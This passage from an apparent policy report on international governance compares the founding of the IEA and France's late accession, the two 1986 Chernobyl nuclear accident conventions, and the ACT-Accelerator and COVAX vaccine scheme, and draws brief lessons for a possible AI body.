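The talks stalled in July 1976. Allan MacEachen of Canada and Manuel Pérez Guerrero of Venezuela, the co-chairmen, needed weeks of secret consultations to restart them, according to Papers Past's *'North-South Dialogue' resumed in Paris*. The conference was due to end that December but ran until June 1977. The industrial countries promised a billion dollars for the poorest countries and accepted the principle of a common fund to steady commodity prices, leaving the details to other negotiations. The two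 sides did not agree on oil prices or debt. They also failed to agree to keep consulting each other about energy, so the conference left no standing body. Williams (1981), in *The Conference on International Economic Cooperation (CIEC) 1975–7*, traces the phrase "North-South dialogue" to the conference.

### France joins

By 1979 France was an observer at the agency. As an observer, it took part in the emergency plan that the board adopted on 11 January 1991, days before the Gulf War began. The plan provided for 2.5 million barrels a day from stocks, savings and other measures. On 27 February, the day before the ceasefire, the French ambassador to the OECD wrote to ask for membership. The board unanimously accepted the request on 24 May.

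The government explained the change in the bill it sent to parliament, the Sénat's *Projet de loi autorisant l'adhésion à l'accord relatif à un programme international*. In 1974 France had seen the agency as a means of confronting the producers. Since then it had become the recognised authority on oil markets and energy policy, and every other Community country belonged to it. The war had shown the value of acting together. The agency was also working with eastern Europe, where France wanted a presence, and it had offered to follow up a producer-consumer seminar that France and Venezuela had organised in Paris in July 1991.

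D'Aillières, who recommended the bill to the Senate, likewise wrote that the agency had given up the defensive attitude of its early years. The bill's supporters had good reason to say that the agency had changed rather than France, since this let France join without admitting a mistake, but the claim was partly true. In February 1992 the agency invited 45 countries, about twenty of them non-members, to discuss relations between producers and consumers, a kind of meeting France had been requesting since 1974. The Senate authorised accession on 29 April 1992, and France became a member that year.

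### The price of going ahead

On one reading, governments have to leave out an objector if they want to act quickly. The founders set up the agency nine months after the Washington communiqué. The conference that France wanted opened 22 months after the communiqué and closed after 40, having achieved very little. If the other twelve governments had agreed to hold the conference first, they would probably have had no agency in 1977. The comparison is not quite fair, because the agency already existed when the conference met, and importers with an emergency scheme had less need of a deal with the exporters. But the April meeting failed over the developing countries' demands, which would have come up anyway.

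The other reading is that incomplete membership reduces an agency's legitimacy and coverage, which the members must repair later. The loss of coverage was small. When France joined, it received 6 of the 100 votes allocated by oil consumption, so the agency had been missing roughly 6% of the group's oil use. France held large stocks even before it joined. In 1991 they ranged from 82 to 94 days of net imports by the agency's measure, against the 90 it required. The sharing scheme was never triggered in those years, so it is unknown whether France would have bid against the members for scarce oil.

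The effect of France's absence on the agency's legitimacy is harder to judge. The treaty allowed the European Community to join as a body, but it had not done so by 1992, and the absence of one of its largest members can only have made joining harder. D'Aillières also complained that the agency remained a "closed club", almost Jobert's phrase, because only OECD countries could join. French membership did not change that. The founders had deliberately excluded oil producers and developing countries that imported oil, and France's absence was a minor part of the legitimacy problem.

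France took almost eighteen years to join the agency, and it made most of the concessions. It had to accept decisions the agency had made without its vote and raise its oil stocks to the required level, which d'Aillières estimated would cost between 1.5 and 2 billion francs. In return, it got three years to build up the stocks and a decision on the use of French in the agency.

The founders could wait for France to join because the scheme worked without it. The scheme would not have worked without American oil, and an AI body without the United States or China would have the same difficulty.

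## How were two nuclear accident treaties written within five months of Chernobyl?

The oil importers had been able to found their agency without France, but a treaty on nuclear accidents would have been nearly useless in 1986 without the Soviet Union, whose reactor had exploded and whose government had not warned other countries. By September, the Soviet government was ready to sign two such treaties.

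### From Forsmark to Vienna

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded in the early hours of 26 April 1986. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, later recalled a telephone call at five that morning about an accident and a fire. The caller said the reactor was intact. According to Gorbachev's account on the Gorbachev Foundation's website, the leadership did not realise until the evening that it had exploded.

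On the morning of 28 April a radiation alarm went off at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres from Chernobyl. The Swedes looked for a leak at home and found none. Because the wind direction suggested that the radiation came from the Soviet Union, Swedish diplomats in Moscow asked for an explanation. Soviet media first reported the accident that day, according to Suspilne, Ukraine's public broadcaster. Gorbachev did not speak about it publicly until 14 May.

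By then several governments had similar ideas. In early May, Australia proposed that the IAEA negotiate one agreement on warning other states of an accident and another on emergency help. On 7 May the Belgian foreign minister sent the European Community his own proposals. According to the IAEA's record of a later debate, Belgium complained that states had no organised way to exchange information when the radioactive cloud arrived. The West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, called for an international meeting.

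Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general and a former Swedish foreign minister, went to the Soviet Union a week after the accident with two nuclear experts and saw the damaged plant from the air. On 21 May, 25 days after the explosion, the agency's Board of Governors decided to call government experts together to draft both agreements.

On 13 June, the Board asked for a special session of the General Conference, the assembly of all member states (IAEA, *Provisional Agenda*, 1986). The rules required the session to be held within 90 days, but it was practical to hold it just before the yearly conference, which was due to open on 29 September. The Board chose 24 September, slightly past the deadline, so the delegates began by suspending the rule.

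Experts from 62 states met in Vienna on 21 July, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). Chaired by a Dutch ambassador, van Gorkom, they adopted drafts of both treaties by consensus on 15 August. Ten days later, more than 500 nuclear specialists began a week in Vienna hearing Soviet experts explain the accident. The General Conference adopted the treaties on 26 September, five months to the day after the explosion.

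The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident entered into force on 27 October 1986 because it needed the consent of only three states. The Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency followed on 26 February 1987. Blix told the United Nations General Assembly that about 60 states had signed by that autumn.

### What the drafters already had

The American expert told the Vienna meeting that his government had made a proposal on the subject in 1981. The IAEA had since published two sets of guidelines, but governments had not been ready for a treaty until the last few months.

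Work on the guidelines began in February 1982, when the IAEA's Board asked for a study of how states could help each other after a nuclear accident. The IAEA's *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* (1984) contained model terms that two states could agree in advance or accept during an emergency. The terms covered who would command a foreign team, pay for it and be liable for any damage it caused. The IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985) covered warnings between neighbouring states. Both sets of guidelines were voluntary. Soviet and American experts attended the 1982 meeting that recommended this work, and both countries sent experts again in 1984 to discuss warnings.

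In 1986 the agency's secretariat prepared working drafts of both treaties for the experts, and the Australian expert called these drafts invaluable. The influence of the guidelines is clearest in the rule on which accidents a state must report.

| | Guideline of 1985 | Convention of 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of accident | An actual or potential release that has crossed or might cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance" | An actual or likely release that has crossed or may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State" |
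| Whom to warn | Neighbours with which the state has made an arrangement | Every state that is or may be physically affected, and the IAEA |
| Practical test | The plant's emergency plan calls for alerting the authorities outside the site, and the emergency zone reaches across the border | None |
| Legal force | A recommendation | An obligation |

The drafters copied the central phrase almost word for word. They also kept most of the list of data that a state should send, and added to it the cause of the accident and the predicted behaviour of the release.

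The experts dropped the guideline's practical test for when officials should give a warning. The test had to change because it was tied to emergency zones, which extend only a limited distance from a plant. Under it, Sweden would have had no right to a warning in April 1986. But the experts did not agree on a replacement, and the treaty is vaguer on this point than the guideline. The Argentine expert complained that the draft ignored the agency's own recommendations on reportable events and joint planning.

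The guidelines had been available since January 1985, but governments lacked the political will to turn them into a treaty until the explosion. Drafting took only four weeks, partly because the experts could take the basic rules from the guidelines. The dispute that lasted until the final day was over nuclear weapons, which the guidelines did not cover.

### Who must warn whom

The Swedish expert noted that no multilateral treaty had previously contained binding obligations of this type. The Australian expert held that states already had a duty to warn under customary law, the unwritten rules that states accept as binding. The adopted text, published in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), places the duty on the state with jurisdiction or control over the facility or activity. The treaty covers "any nuclear reactor wherever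 located" (including military reactors), plants that make or process nuclear fuel, waste facilities, the transport of nuclear fuel, and radioactive power sources in space.

The warning goes out in two steps:

1. The state must notify the countries that may be affected "forthwith", either directly or through the IAEA, and must notify the IAEA itself. It reports what kind of accident has happened, when, and exactly where "where appropriate". The IAEA must pass the news on at once to the treaty's members, its own member states, any other state that may be affected and the relevant international organisations.
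2. The state must then "promptly" send the data that others need to protect their people. These include the facility involved, the assumed or known cause, the quantity and composition of the release and the height it has reached. The state must also report weather and water conditions, radiation measurements and the protective steps it has taken or planned. It sends only what it has at the time, and adds to it as the emergency develops.

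Each member names an authority that can send and receive warnings at any hour, and the IAEA keeps the list. A state must also answer an affected country's requests for more information as far as is reasonably practicable. The treaty sets no deadline in hours or days.

If the treaty had been in force in April 1986, the Soviet Union would have had to warn its neighbours as soon as it judged that radioactive material might cross a border. By Gorbachev's account, it would have reached that judgement by the evening of 26 April. Sweden would have been warned roughly a day and a half before the alarm at Forsmark. This assumes that Soviet officials would have been honest, because the state where the accident happens decides whether the danger abroad is serious enough to report.

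### Asking for help and paying for it

Under the assistance convention, a state affected by a nuclear accident can ask any other member for help, directly or through the IAEA, even if the accident began elsewhere. The state specifies what it needs. Each member it asks must quickly decide whether it can help and on what terms, but none is obliged to help. Members also tell the IAEA in advance which experts, equipment and materials they could lend. The agency passes on requests, offers whatever resources it has set aside for emergencies and, if asked, co-ordinates the help.

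Since nobody has to help, the treaty's main practical use is to settle in advance the questions that could hold up a rescue team at the border, as the Swedish expert argued in Vienna. The requesting state directs the operation on its territory, while the foreign team keeps its own leader. Team members are immune from arrest and pay no tax or duty on their equipment, and countries on the way should let them through. Most of these rules came from the 1984 guidelines.

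The drafters changed the rule on costs. Under the guidelines, the requesting state paid unless the two sides agreed otherwise. Under the treaty, the helper may offer its services free, and it must consider the needs of developing countries and of countries without nuclear facilities when deciding whether to charge. If it does charge, the requesting state must reimburse it promptly, though the helper can waive the bill later.

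The rules on damage favour the helper. If a foreign team causes death, injury or loss while helping, the requesting state may not sue. It must deal with claims from third parties, and must compensate the helper for dead or injured staff and lost equipment, except where the individuals concerned caused the harm by wilful misconduct. The Argentine expert objected that the requesting state would have to pay for both the accident and its rescuers' mistakes. The American expert said these terms would make it easier for his government to offer help. As a compromise, a state can opt out of all or some of these rules when it joins.

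### The quarrel over nuclear weapons

Most delegations wanted the treaty to require warning of every nuclear accident, including those involving weapons. On 11 August seven states, among them France, India and Japan, proposed wording that would have covered all accidents without mentioning weapons. Iran wanted the treaty to name weapons and weapon tests.

According to the Iranian expert, two countries kept weapons accidents out of the treaty. The American expert admitted that until the day before the final meeting his instructions had been to oppose any reference to weapons, "whether implicit or explicit". He cited national security and added that such accidents were not a large enough hazard to include. The Indian expert replied that if they were so unlikely, the nuclear powers would lose nothing by promising to report them, because they would have virtually nothing to report.

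On the last morning the chairman found the wording that became Article 3. Under it, states "may notify" others of accidents that the treaty does not otherwise cover, though they are not obliged to. But the experts from the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and China said that their governments would report weapons accidents voluntarily, and this persuaded the others to accept the article. France, which had wanted the widest scope, maintained that states could withhold information if their national security was at risk. The final meeting opened at 4.30 and was over by 6.25 that evening.

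Several delegations gave way reluctantly. Spain had repeatedly threatened to stay out of the treaty. The Indian expert said that the drafts had "congenital defects" and would let some countries do as they pleased while the rest followed the new rules, but he did not block them. Any delegation could have prevented a consensus, and a treaty without the Americans would have been a poor result for everyone else. The critics had also made a substantial gain by keeping military reactors in the text. The Australian expert thought that binding rules for civil and military plants in one multilateral treaty would be unique.

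### What else the drafters left out

Neither treaty defines "radiological safety significance". Governments disagreed widely about what was dangerous, so a release that was significant in one country might not have been in another. The IAEA's *Record of the First Plenary Meeting* (1987) lists the limits for radioactive iodine in milk that Blix gave the special session. Britain and Sweden considered milk unfit to drink at 2,000 becquerels, Poland at 1,000, Hungary at 500, Austria at 370 and the West German state of Hesse at 20.

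Austria, Italy and Switzerland had proposed a clearer trigger. A state would have to warn others as soon as it took emergency measures to protect its own population. The Swiss expert pointed out that the wind can change and that neighbours need time to prepare before the radioactivity reaches them. Opponents said the proposal went beyond the Board's instructions. The Dutch expert accepted the final text on the understanding that it would cover an accident requiring such measures anyway. The Italian expert refused to join the consensus on the treaty's scope, though Italy is now one of the 136 parties listed on the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's page *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

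Neither treaty provides compensation for people harmed by an accident in another country. The expert from Luxembourg, which had no nuclear plant but a large one near its border, said his government was therefore very unlikely to sign the assistance convention. He found it unacceptable that a state could cause an accident and then charge its victims for helping them. West Germany wanted the polluter to pay, and Britain also supported an international system of compensation, but the experts left the matter for later.

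The treaties also contain no penalties. If two states disagree about the meaning or application of either treaty, they must consult each other. After a year, either state can take the dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but a state can opt out of arbitration and the Court when it joins. The French and Indonesian experts said at the drafting meeting that their governments might do so or intended to.

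The treaties gave the IAEA new work but no money for it. The Belgian, American and Brazilian experts welcomed the lack of extra costs. The Swedish expert warned that the agency would need strong support from its members to handle the additional work.

These omissions made the treaties faster to negotiate. Covering compensation alone would have meant deciding who owed what for Chernobyl, or at least for the next accident like it, and it is hard to imagine the Soviet government settling that in four weeks.

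### Why the Soviet Union agreed

The Soviet Union needed little persuading because it was one of the states proposing a warning system. Gorbachev made four proposals in his television speech of 14 May. The first, according to the US Embassy in Moscow's *Chernobyl' Update* (1986), was an international regime for the safe development of nuclear energy, with a system for reporting reactor accidents. In *Letter from Mr. M. Gorbachev* (1986), he then told Blix that notification was "the first thing that is required" and that emergency assistance should come with it. He suggested that a special convention or conventions could cover both. Gorbachev (1986) also wrote in similar terms to the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher.

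Gorbachev had obvious reasons to want such a treaty. His government was accused of secrecy, and proposing rules for the future let him respond without admitting that it had broken any existing ones. In his letter to Blix, he counted 152 accidents at nuclear power plants around the world that had released radioactivity. This presented Chernobyl as one of many accidents and the lack of a warning system as a problem for every country. He also wanted to stop other governments from using nuclear accidents to increase tension between states.

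The Soviet leadership also intended to continue building reactors. Boris Shcherbina, who led the Soviet delegation in September, said his country would keep to its nuclear programme up to the year 2000. Blix told the same session that hostility to nuclear power had grown in many countries, and most of the governments represented hoped better co-operation would restore confidence. The American, British and West German delegates defended nuclear power.

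Gorbachev also wanted a ban on nuclear tests, which the Soviet Union had suspended unilaterally, but the Americans did not share this aim. He ended his letter by calling for a ban, arguing that if a peaceful plant could cause such a disaster, people should imagine what weapons would do. An international conference on Chernobyl gave him an audience for this argument.

The White House disliked the speech but supported its main proposal. In a statement on 14 May, it complained of "unfounded charges" against the United States and backed "prompt reporting on accidents" (Reagan Library, 1986). The two governments disagreed about blame but wanted the same treaty. In September, the American delegate said that the special session would have been unnecessary if one country had met its international responsibilities, then announced that the United States would sign.

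Choosing the IAEA also made agreement easier, because the Soviet Union was already a member and had worked on the guidelines. Gorbachev called the agency "the chief link" in the system he had in mind, and wanted its members to give it more money and a special fund for emergencies.

The treaties also demanded very little of the Soviet Union. They did not apply to Chernobyl itself, and they gave foreigners no right to inspect Soviet plants. Gorbachev's public statements do not show which of these reasons mattered most to him. The need to repair the damage from the first days of silence was probably the most urgent, since it explains why he put notification first.

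### Eight years for safety rules

The 1986 treaties help other countries cope with an accident. Several governments also wanted binding rules to prevent one. At the special session, the Austrian foreign minister asked the IAEA to draw up compulsory safety standards and check whether states obeyed them. West Germany wanted the agency's existing recommendations to become mandatory and its safety review teams, which had come only by invitation, to visit regularly. The Soviet Union proposed an agreement under which countries with nuclear plants would follow the agency's technical recommendations.

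Blix was sympathetic but expected difficulties. He said shipping and aviation had long had binding international rules because ships share sea lanes and aircraft share airspace. Each reactor stands in one state, and reactors differ in design and location, so one set of rules would not easily fit them all. The British delegate ruled out an international inspectorate because reactors varied, language would be a problem and inspectors needed to be close to the plants they inspected. In a message to the session, President Reagan stressed that each country was responsible for the safety of its own nuclear programme. According to the IAEA's record of the debate, Italy also regarded safety as a national responsibility but wanted every country to adopt standards at least as strict as the international ones.

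In O'Brien and Gowan's terms, safety standards would have been a much deeper commitment than the duty to warn. A government that promises to report accidents has to do almost nothing until one happens. Safety rules would have applied every day to the 382 nuclear power plants then in operation, and might have forced their owners to rebuild or close some of them. The proposals went to an expert group. A UK government file describes plans for a meeting in November 1986 and a further Board meeting in mid-December to approve the agency's new programme. The agency's standards remained voluntary.

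The idea returned in 1991, after the communist governments of eastern Europe had fallen and Western experts had begun examining the old Soviet-designed reactors there. An IAEA conference in Vienna that September called for a treaty on nuclear safety. Government experts began drafting it in 1992, and a diplomatic conference adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety on 17 June 1994, more than eight years after the explosion. It entered into force on 24 October 1996.

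Even then governments accepted only general principles, not the detailed compulsory standards that Austria had asked for. The convention requires each member to license its plants, assess their safety, prepare for emergencies and have a regulator that is separate from the bodies promoting nuclear energy. Every three years or so members submit reports on how they are doing this, and the other members question them at a meeting in Vienna. The convention provides for no inspections or penalties. It also applies only to civilian power plants on land, while the duty to report accidents had included military reactors from the start.

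## How was a global scheme for COVID-19 vaccines and tests set up within weeks?

On 24 April 2020, twelve weeks after WHO declared COVID-19 an international emergency, a group of health organisations launched the Access to COVID-19 Tools Accelerator, or ACT-Accelerator, a worldwide effort to develop tests, treatments and vaccines and share them fairly between countries. The Chernobyl treaties had taken five months. The ACT-Accelerator was set up faster mainly because its founders did not write a treaty.

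### The launch of the ACT-Accelerator

G20 leaders called for a joint effort in March 2020, according to WHO's *G20 leaders boost support of the Access to COVID-19 Tools (ACT) Accelerator* (2021). WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, hosted the 90-minute online launch a few weeks later with the French president, the president of the European Commission and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation. The virus had by then killed at least 195,313 people, according to CIDRAP's *WHO, partners unveil massive COVID-19 vaccine, treatment effort*. The hosts initially sought €7.5 billion (about $8.1 billion). The United States and China did not take part, according to KFF's *WHO, European Commission, Other Partners Launch €7.5B Accelerator For COVID-19 Health Tools*.

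In their founding text, *Commitment and Call to Action*, the founders called the scheme a "time-limited collaboration". Seven organisations stood behind it at first. These were WHO, the Gates Foundation, the British medical charity Wellcome and four specialised funds:

- Gavi, which buys vaccines for poorer countries
- the Global Fund, which fights AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria
- Unitaid, which helps bring new drugs and tests to poorer countries
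- the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which pays for research on vaccines against epidemics

WHO was the only one of the seven founders in which every state has a seat, so the founders did not have to get 194 governments to agree or wait for parliaments to approve anything.

The ACT-Accelerator had no legal status, and WHO insisted that it was "not a decision-making body or a new organization". Existing organisations signed its contracts and held its money. It meets the test of having members, tasks and staff only because those organisations lent it their own.

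The founders divided the work into three "pillars", for vaccines, treatments and tests, and a fourth group that helped health systems use them. CEPI, Gavi and WHO ran the vaccines pillar, known as COVAX, and UNICEF, the UN children's agency, became a formal partner in 2021. Unitaid and Wellcome led on treatments, and the Global Fund and FIND, a diagnostics non-profit, led on tests.

Several parts of COVAX existed before the pandemic. Gavi and UNICEF already had experience of ordering vaccines in advance, and Gavi had run a similar donor fund for pneumococcal vaccines. The founders also wanted to avoid a repeat of the 2009 H1N1 flu pandemic, when poorer countries had to wait until richer ones donated their surplus doses. But nobody had ever tried to buy and share out a vaccine for the whole world, as Cooper, Jain and colleagues (2023) point out in *COVAX Facility and AMC Formative Review and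 Baseline Study*. Gavi's board commissioned the review from Itad, an outside consultancy.

### How COVAX was meant to work

Gavi hosted the COVAX Facility, the part of COVAX that bought vaccines, and was legally responsible to manufacturers, donors and recipients. An office inside Gavi's secretariat managed it. By Cooper and colleagues' count, 193 participants joined. The scheme worked in four steps:

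1. **Joining.** Richer countries joined as "self-financing" participants and paid for their own doses. Donors paid for 92 poorer countries through a fund called the Advance Market Commitment.
2. **Ordering.** Gavi added up the demand and the money and signed advance purchase agreements with manufacturers. It promised to buy vaccines that might still fail in trials, and spread the risk by ordering several different ones.
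3. **Accepting the risk of side effects.** Manufacturers refused to bear this risk in an emergency. Recipient governments had to indemnify them, and WHO ran a compensation scheme for people in the donor-funded countries whom a vaccine seriously harmed.
4. **Sharing and shipping.** The partners divided the available doses among the participants, at first broadly in proportion to population. UNICEF and its counterpart in the Americas, the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), handled buying and delivery.

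Rich and poor governments both had reasons to join COVAX. If the vaccine a rich government had ordered failed, it could fall back on COVAX's wider selection. Poor governments got a place in a queue for vaccines that they could not have afforded to join alone. Their combined orders were supposed to be large enough that manufacturers would lower prices and build more capacity.

The design depended on rich countries buying a good part of their vaccine through COVAX. But by the time the design was final, the United States, the European Union, China and Russia had indicated that they would not take part in the joint buying. Britain pressed for self-financing countries to be allowed in, and donors later won an "optional" contract that gave these countries more choice. Self-financing countries could also cover a larger share of their population than donor-funded countries could, which many people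 considered unfair. Gavi accepted these terms to keep the support of influential donors, some of whom linked their donations to the optional contract.

### Sharing ten million doses

As a simplified example of the population rule's effect, suppose COVAX has 10 million doses to share among three countries, and each person needs two. Country A is rich and has already vaccinated 40% of its people with doses it bought itself. Country B has vaccinated 10%, and Country C has vaccinated nobody.

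| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population (millions) | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |
| Already vaccinated | 40% | 10% | 0% | |
| **Doses by population share (millions)** | 5 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| Vaccinated afterwards | 45% | 15% | 5% | |
| **Doses to the least vaccinated first (millions)** | 0 | 3.6 | 6.4 | 10 |
| Vaccinated afterwards | 40% | 16% | 16% | |

Ten million doses cover 5% of the combined population, so under the population rule every country vaccinates another 5% of its people. Half of the doses go to A, which needs them least, and the gap between A and C stays at 40 percentage points.

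Under the second rule, C first receives 4 million doses to catch up with B. The two then share the other 6 million in proportion to population, and both reach 16%. But A has paid to join and gets nothing, so it would have little reason to join next time.

Until September 2021, COVAX broadly followed the population rule, without counting doses that countries had obtained elsewhere. From then on it gave more weight to low coverage. Cooper and colleagues conclude that the earlier method produced less equality than COVAX could have achieved with the same doses.

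### Doses against targets

The first COVAX doses arrived in India in January 2021. The first international shipment reached Ghana on 24 February, ten months after the launch, and six weeks later COVAX had delivered 38 million doses to 100 countries. This was very quick by past standards, as poorer countries had typically waited years for new vaccines.

COVAX then fell far behind its plans. It aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021, including 950 million to the donor-funded countries, but delivered just under 1 billion. The donor-funded countries received 833 million, close to their target, but most of the doses arrived in the last months of the year, after rich countries had already vaccinated much of their population. Low-income countries had few alternatives. COVAX supplied 79% of the vaccines they received in 2021, compared with about 1% for the self-financing rich countries.

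The largest setback was India's decision to halt vaccine exports. The Serum Institute of India was COVAX's most important supplier for the donor-funded countries, and deliveries were small and irregular for the first half of 2021. Gavi and the Gates Foundation had helped pay for the institute's extra capacity, which the Indian government could now use for its own people. India was one of the donor-funded countries, so the doses still protected people in a poorer country, but countries such as Ghana and Malawi could not plan vaccination campaigns around those doses.

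Rich countries' own purchases did more lasting damage. COVAX's designers had expected such purchases, but not at that scale or speed. COVAX had less money than its competitors and could not outbid them for early deliveries. Later in 2021 the same countries began donating surplus doses, and by the end of the year COVAX had shipped 470 million of them, nearly half of all the doses it had delivered. Some donated doses arrived close to their expiry date. The founders had left donations out of the original design because of what had happened with H1N1.

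Money also arrived late. By December 2020 donors had pledged $2.4 billion to the fund for poorer countries, but Gavi had received only $400 million. Most donor governments needed approval from their parliaments before they could pay. Gavi could have covered the shortfall with its own reserves, but its audit and finance committee at first forbade this. A year later the fund had $10.1 billion in pledges and $8.2 billion in cash, which the reviewers consider unprecedented for a health initiative.

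It is less certain that earlier money would have brought earlier vaccines. Cooper and colleagues could not establish whether a cash shortage delayed the contracts much, or whether earlier contracts would have brought earlier deliveries. COVAX had already ordered the Indian doses when the exports stopped. Cash in the summer of 2020 might have secured other suppliers, but COVAX would still have been bidding against governments with far larger budgets.

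By 2023 the shortage had turned into a surplus. The donor-funded countries had said they would need nearly 550 million doses that year but requested only 120 million. In May WHO ended the international emergency, and its experts no longer gave priority to vaccinating healthy children and teenagers. According to Gavi's *COVAX Update* (2023), COVAX had delivered 1.97 billion doses to 146 countries by 2 October, just short of its target for the end of 2021. Of these, 1.76 billion went to 87 donor-funded countries. COVAX closed at the end of the year.

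### Deaths averted

Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that COVAX's doses helped avert 2.7 million deaths in the 92 poorer countries by the end of 2022, according to Health Policy Watch's *COVAX Vaccines Helped Avert 2.7 Million COVID Deaths*. Gavi estimates that all COVID-19 vaccines together averted 13.3 million deaths in these countries, so COVAX accounts for about a fifth. In the low-income countries alone, its share was three-quarters.

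Figures like these come from models and depend on assumptions about what would have happened without COVAX. Some countries would have bought or been given other doses, perhaps later. Low-income countries had the fewest other suppliers, so the estimate is probably most reliable for them. COVAX also made the most difference in those countries by any measure.

### What the critics said and how the organisers replied

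The harshest criticism came from Africa. Strive Masiyiwa, the African Union's envoy for COVID-19 supplies, spoke bitterly after Africans had watched for months as Europeans and North Americans were vaccinated. Even African governments with money had found no vaccines to buy, according to Health Policy Watch's *COVAX, the Global COVID-19 Vaccine Platform, was ‘Too Ambitious’*.

Cooper and colleagues trace part of the resentment to the way COVAX began. A small group designed it, and donor governments and the pharmaceutical industry had far more influence than the countries that would depend on it. Gavi's staff left out most poorer countries and campaign groups because they expected consultation to slow them down. Poorer countries later got a group of their own, but up to 400 people joined its calls, so most could only listen. Several African countries felt more ownership of the African Union's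 separate buying scheme than of COVAX.

The organisers replied that speed was essential and that they had expected the pandemic to last only about twelve months. This is a good defence of the first weeks but a weaker one of the following year, when COVAX still relied mainly on the campaign groups that already had seats on Gavi's board. The ACT-Accelerator as a whole had no council of governments until September 2020, and that council could only advise.

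Consulting recipient countries might have helped with problems inside those countries, which their own officials knew best, though it would not have stopped rich countries from buying first. Gavi assumed that the World Bank and others would pay for refrigerators, health workers and transport. Gavi approved $775 million for these needs only in June 2021, and little of the money had reached countries by the end of that year.

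Accountability was another complaint. The founders had resolved to avoid creating new bodies, but COVAX ended up with 18 new committees and groups and at least nine adapted ones, with more than 550 members. Almost all of them could only advise the office that ran the scheme. Donors could call the managers to account but recipients could not. It was also not always clear who was responsible for what, because Gavi, WHO and UNICEF led the work together. Normally, Gavi pays the other two for specific tasks and checks the results. *Governing the Access to COVID-19 Tools Accelerator* (Moon, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) also called for more participation and transparency across the whole partnership.

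The critics also wanted COVAX to publish its contracts and name the companies and governments that were holding up supplies. Gavi's staff said confidentiality agreements prevented them from discussing individual deals. They also doubted that public criticism would have changed much, since rich governments were under strong pressure at home to vaccinate their own people first. The reviewers think more openness would probably have influenced the manufacturers at least, because large drug companies care about their reputation. In late 2021 COVAX began to criticise hoarding and export bans openly.

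Norway and South Africa, which chaired the ACT-Accelerator's council, commissioned a second, external evaluation of the whole scheme in July 2022. It concluded that a future pandemic would need a different model. The evaluators had only three months and relied on more than 100 interviews and 71 survey responses, according to the Norwegian government's *Lessons learned from the independent evaluation of the ACT-Accelerator*. WHO (2022) acknowledged these limits but welcomed the inclusion of views from African, Asian and South American countries, which earlier reviews had often missed. Cooper and colleagues also received responses from few representatives of the 92 donor-funded countries. The evidence therefore probably under-represents the people with most reason to complain.

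### The slow route: the Pandemic Agreement

In December 2021, the World Health Assembly, which represents all 194 WHO members, decided at a special session to negotiate the Pandemic Agreement. This was only the second special session since WHO was founded, according to UN News (2021).

The ACT-Accelerator launched about a month after the G20 called for it, while the Pandemic Agreement took almost three and a half years from this decision to adoption. In committee, 124 states voted for the text, none voted against and 11 abstained, including Italy, Poland, Russia and Israel, according to IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement* (2025). The full Assembly adopted it by consensus the next day. To reassure governments worried about sovereignty, the negotiators included a provision that WHO may not order any country to impose lockdowns or vaccination.

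The agreement addresses the weakness that hurt COVAX most. Manufacturers that join its system would give WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests as they make them during a pandemic, according to PAHO's *World Health Assembly adopts historic Pandemic Agreement* (2025). WHO would distribute these according to risk and need, so poorer countries would not have to compete on price. In exchange, countries would quickly share the samples and genetic data of dangerous pathogens that manufacturers need to make the products.

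The unfinished annex will set out the details of this exchange, and no state can sign or ratify the agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex. It was due in May 2026, but by the start of that month the negotiators knew they needed more time, and on 22 May the Assembly gave them another year.

Much of the dispute is about when a company's obligations begin. The African countries want pathogen samples and data to stay under the control of the countries that provide them. A manufacturer would have to accept the provider's conditions and sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO before getting access. The European Union wants to keep today's laboratories and databases and connect them through common rules, with different conditions for different users. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, reports that both sides accept legally binding contracts in principle. The EU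 and other industrial countries fear that strict conditions from the first stage of research would slow scientists down or drive them to other sources.

The ACT-Accelerator's founders were able to start within weeks partly because they relied on voluntary contributions and left open how countries could avoid depending on charity. Having seen in 2021 that promises of solidarity meant little, more than 80 states, mostly in Africa and the developing world, proposed model contracts in December 2025. When the talks opened in November 2026, Indonesia's delegate said that no country wanted to depend on charity in the next pandemic (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

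In September 2026 delegates were still discussing some basic terms, including what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential" and whether to exclude influenza viruses, according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026). Some delegations saw no reason to rush. Anne-Claire Amprou, a French diplomat who had helped bring the main agreement to consensus, became a co-chair at the November session.

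If WHO's members finish the annex to the Pandemic Agreement by May 2027, as they plan, the agreement will open for signature and need 60 ratifications to take effect. WHO's only earlier treaty of this kind, the tobacco convention of 2003, took about two years to enter into force. At the same pace, the Pandemic Agreement would become binding in 2029, more than five years after COVAX closed.

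## Which other shocks led to a new body within months?

The UN Security Council created its Counter-Terrorism Committee 17 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, faster than the twelve weeks the ACT-Accelerator took. The financial crisis of 2008 and the Ebola epidemic of 2014 also led to new bodies within months. All three responses drew on earlier arrangements, though to very different degrees.

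### The Counter-Terrorism Committee

The Security Council met at 10.50 p.m. on 28 September 2001, unanimously adopted Resolution 1373 and adjourned at 10.53, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Wide-Ranging Anti-Terrorism Resolution* (2001). Its fifteen members had evidently agreed on the text beforehand.

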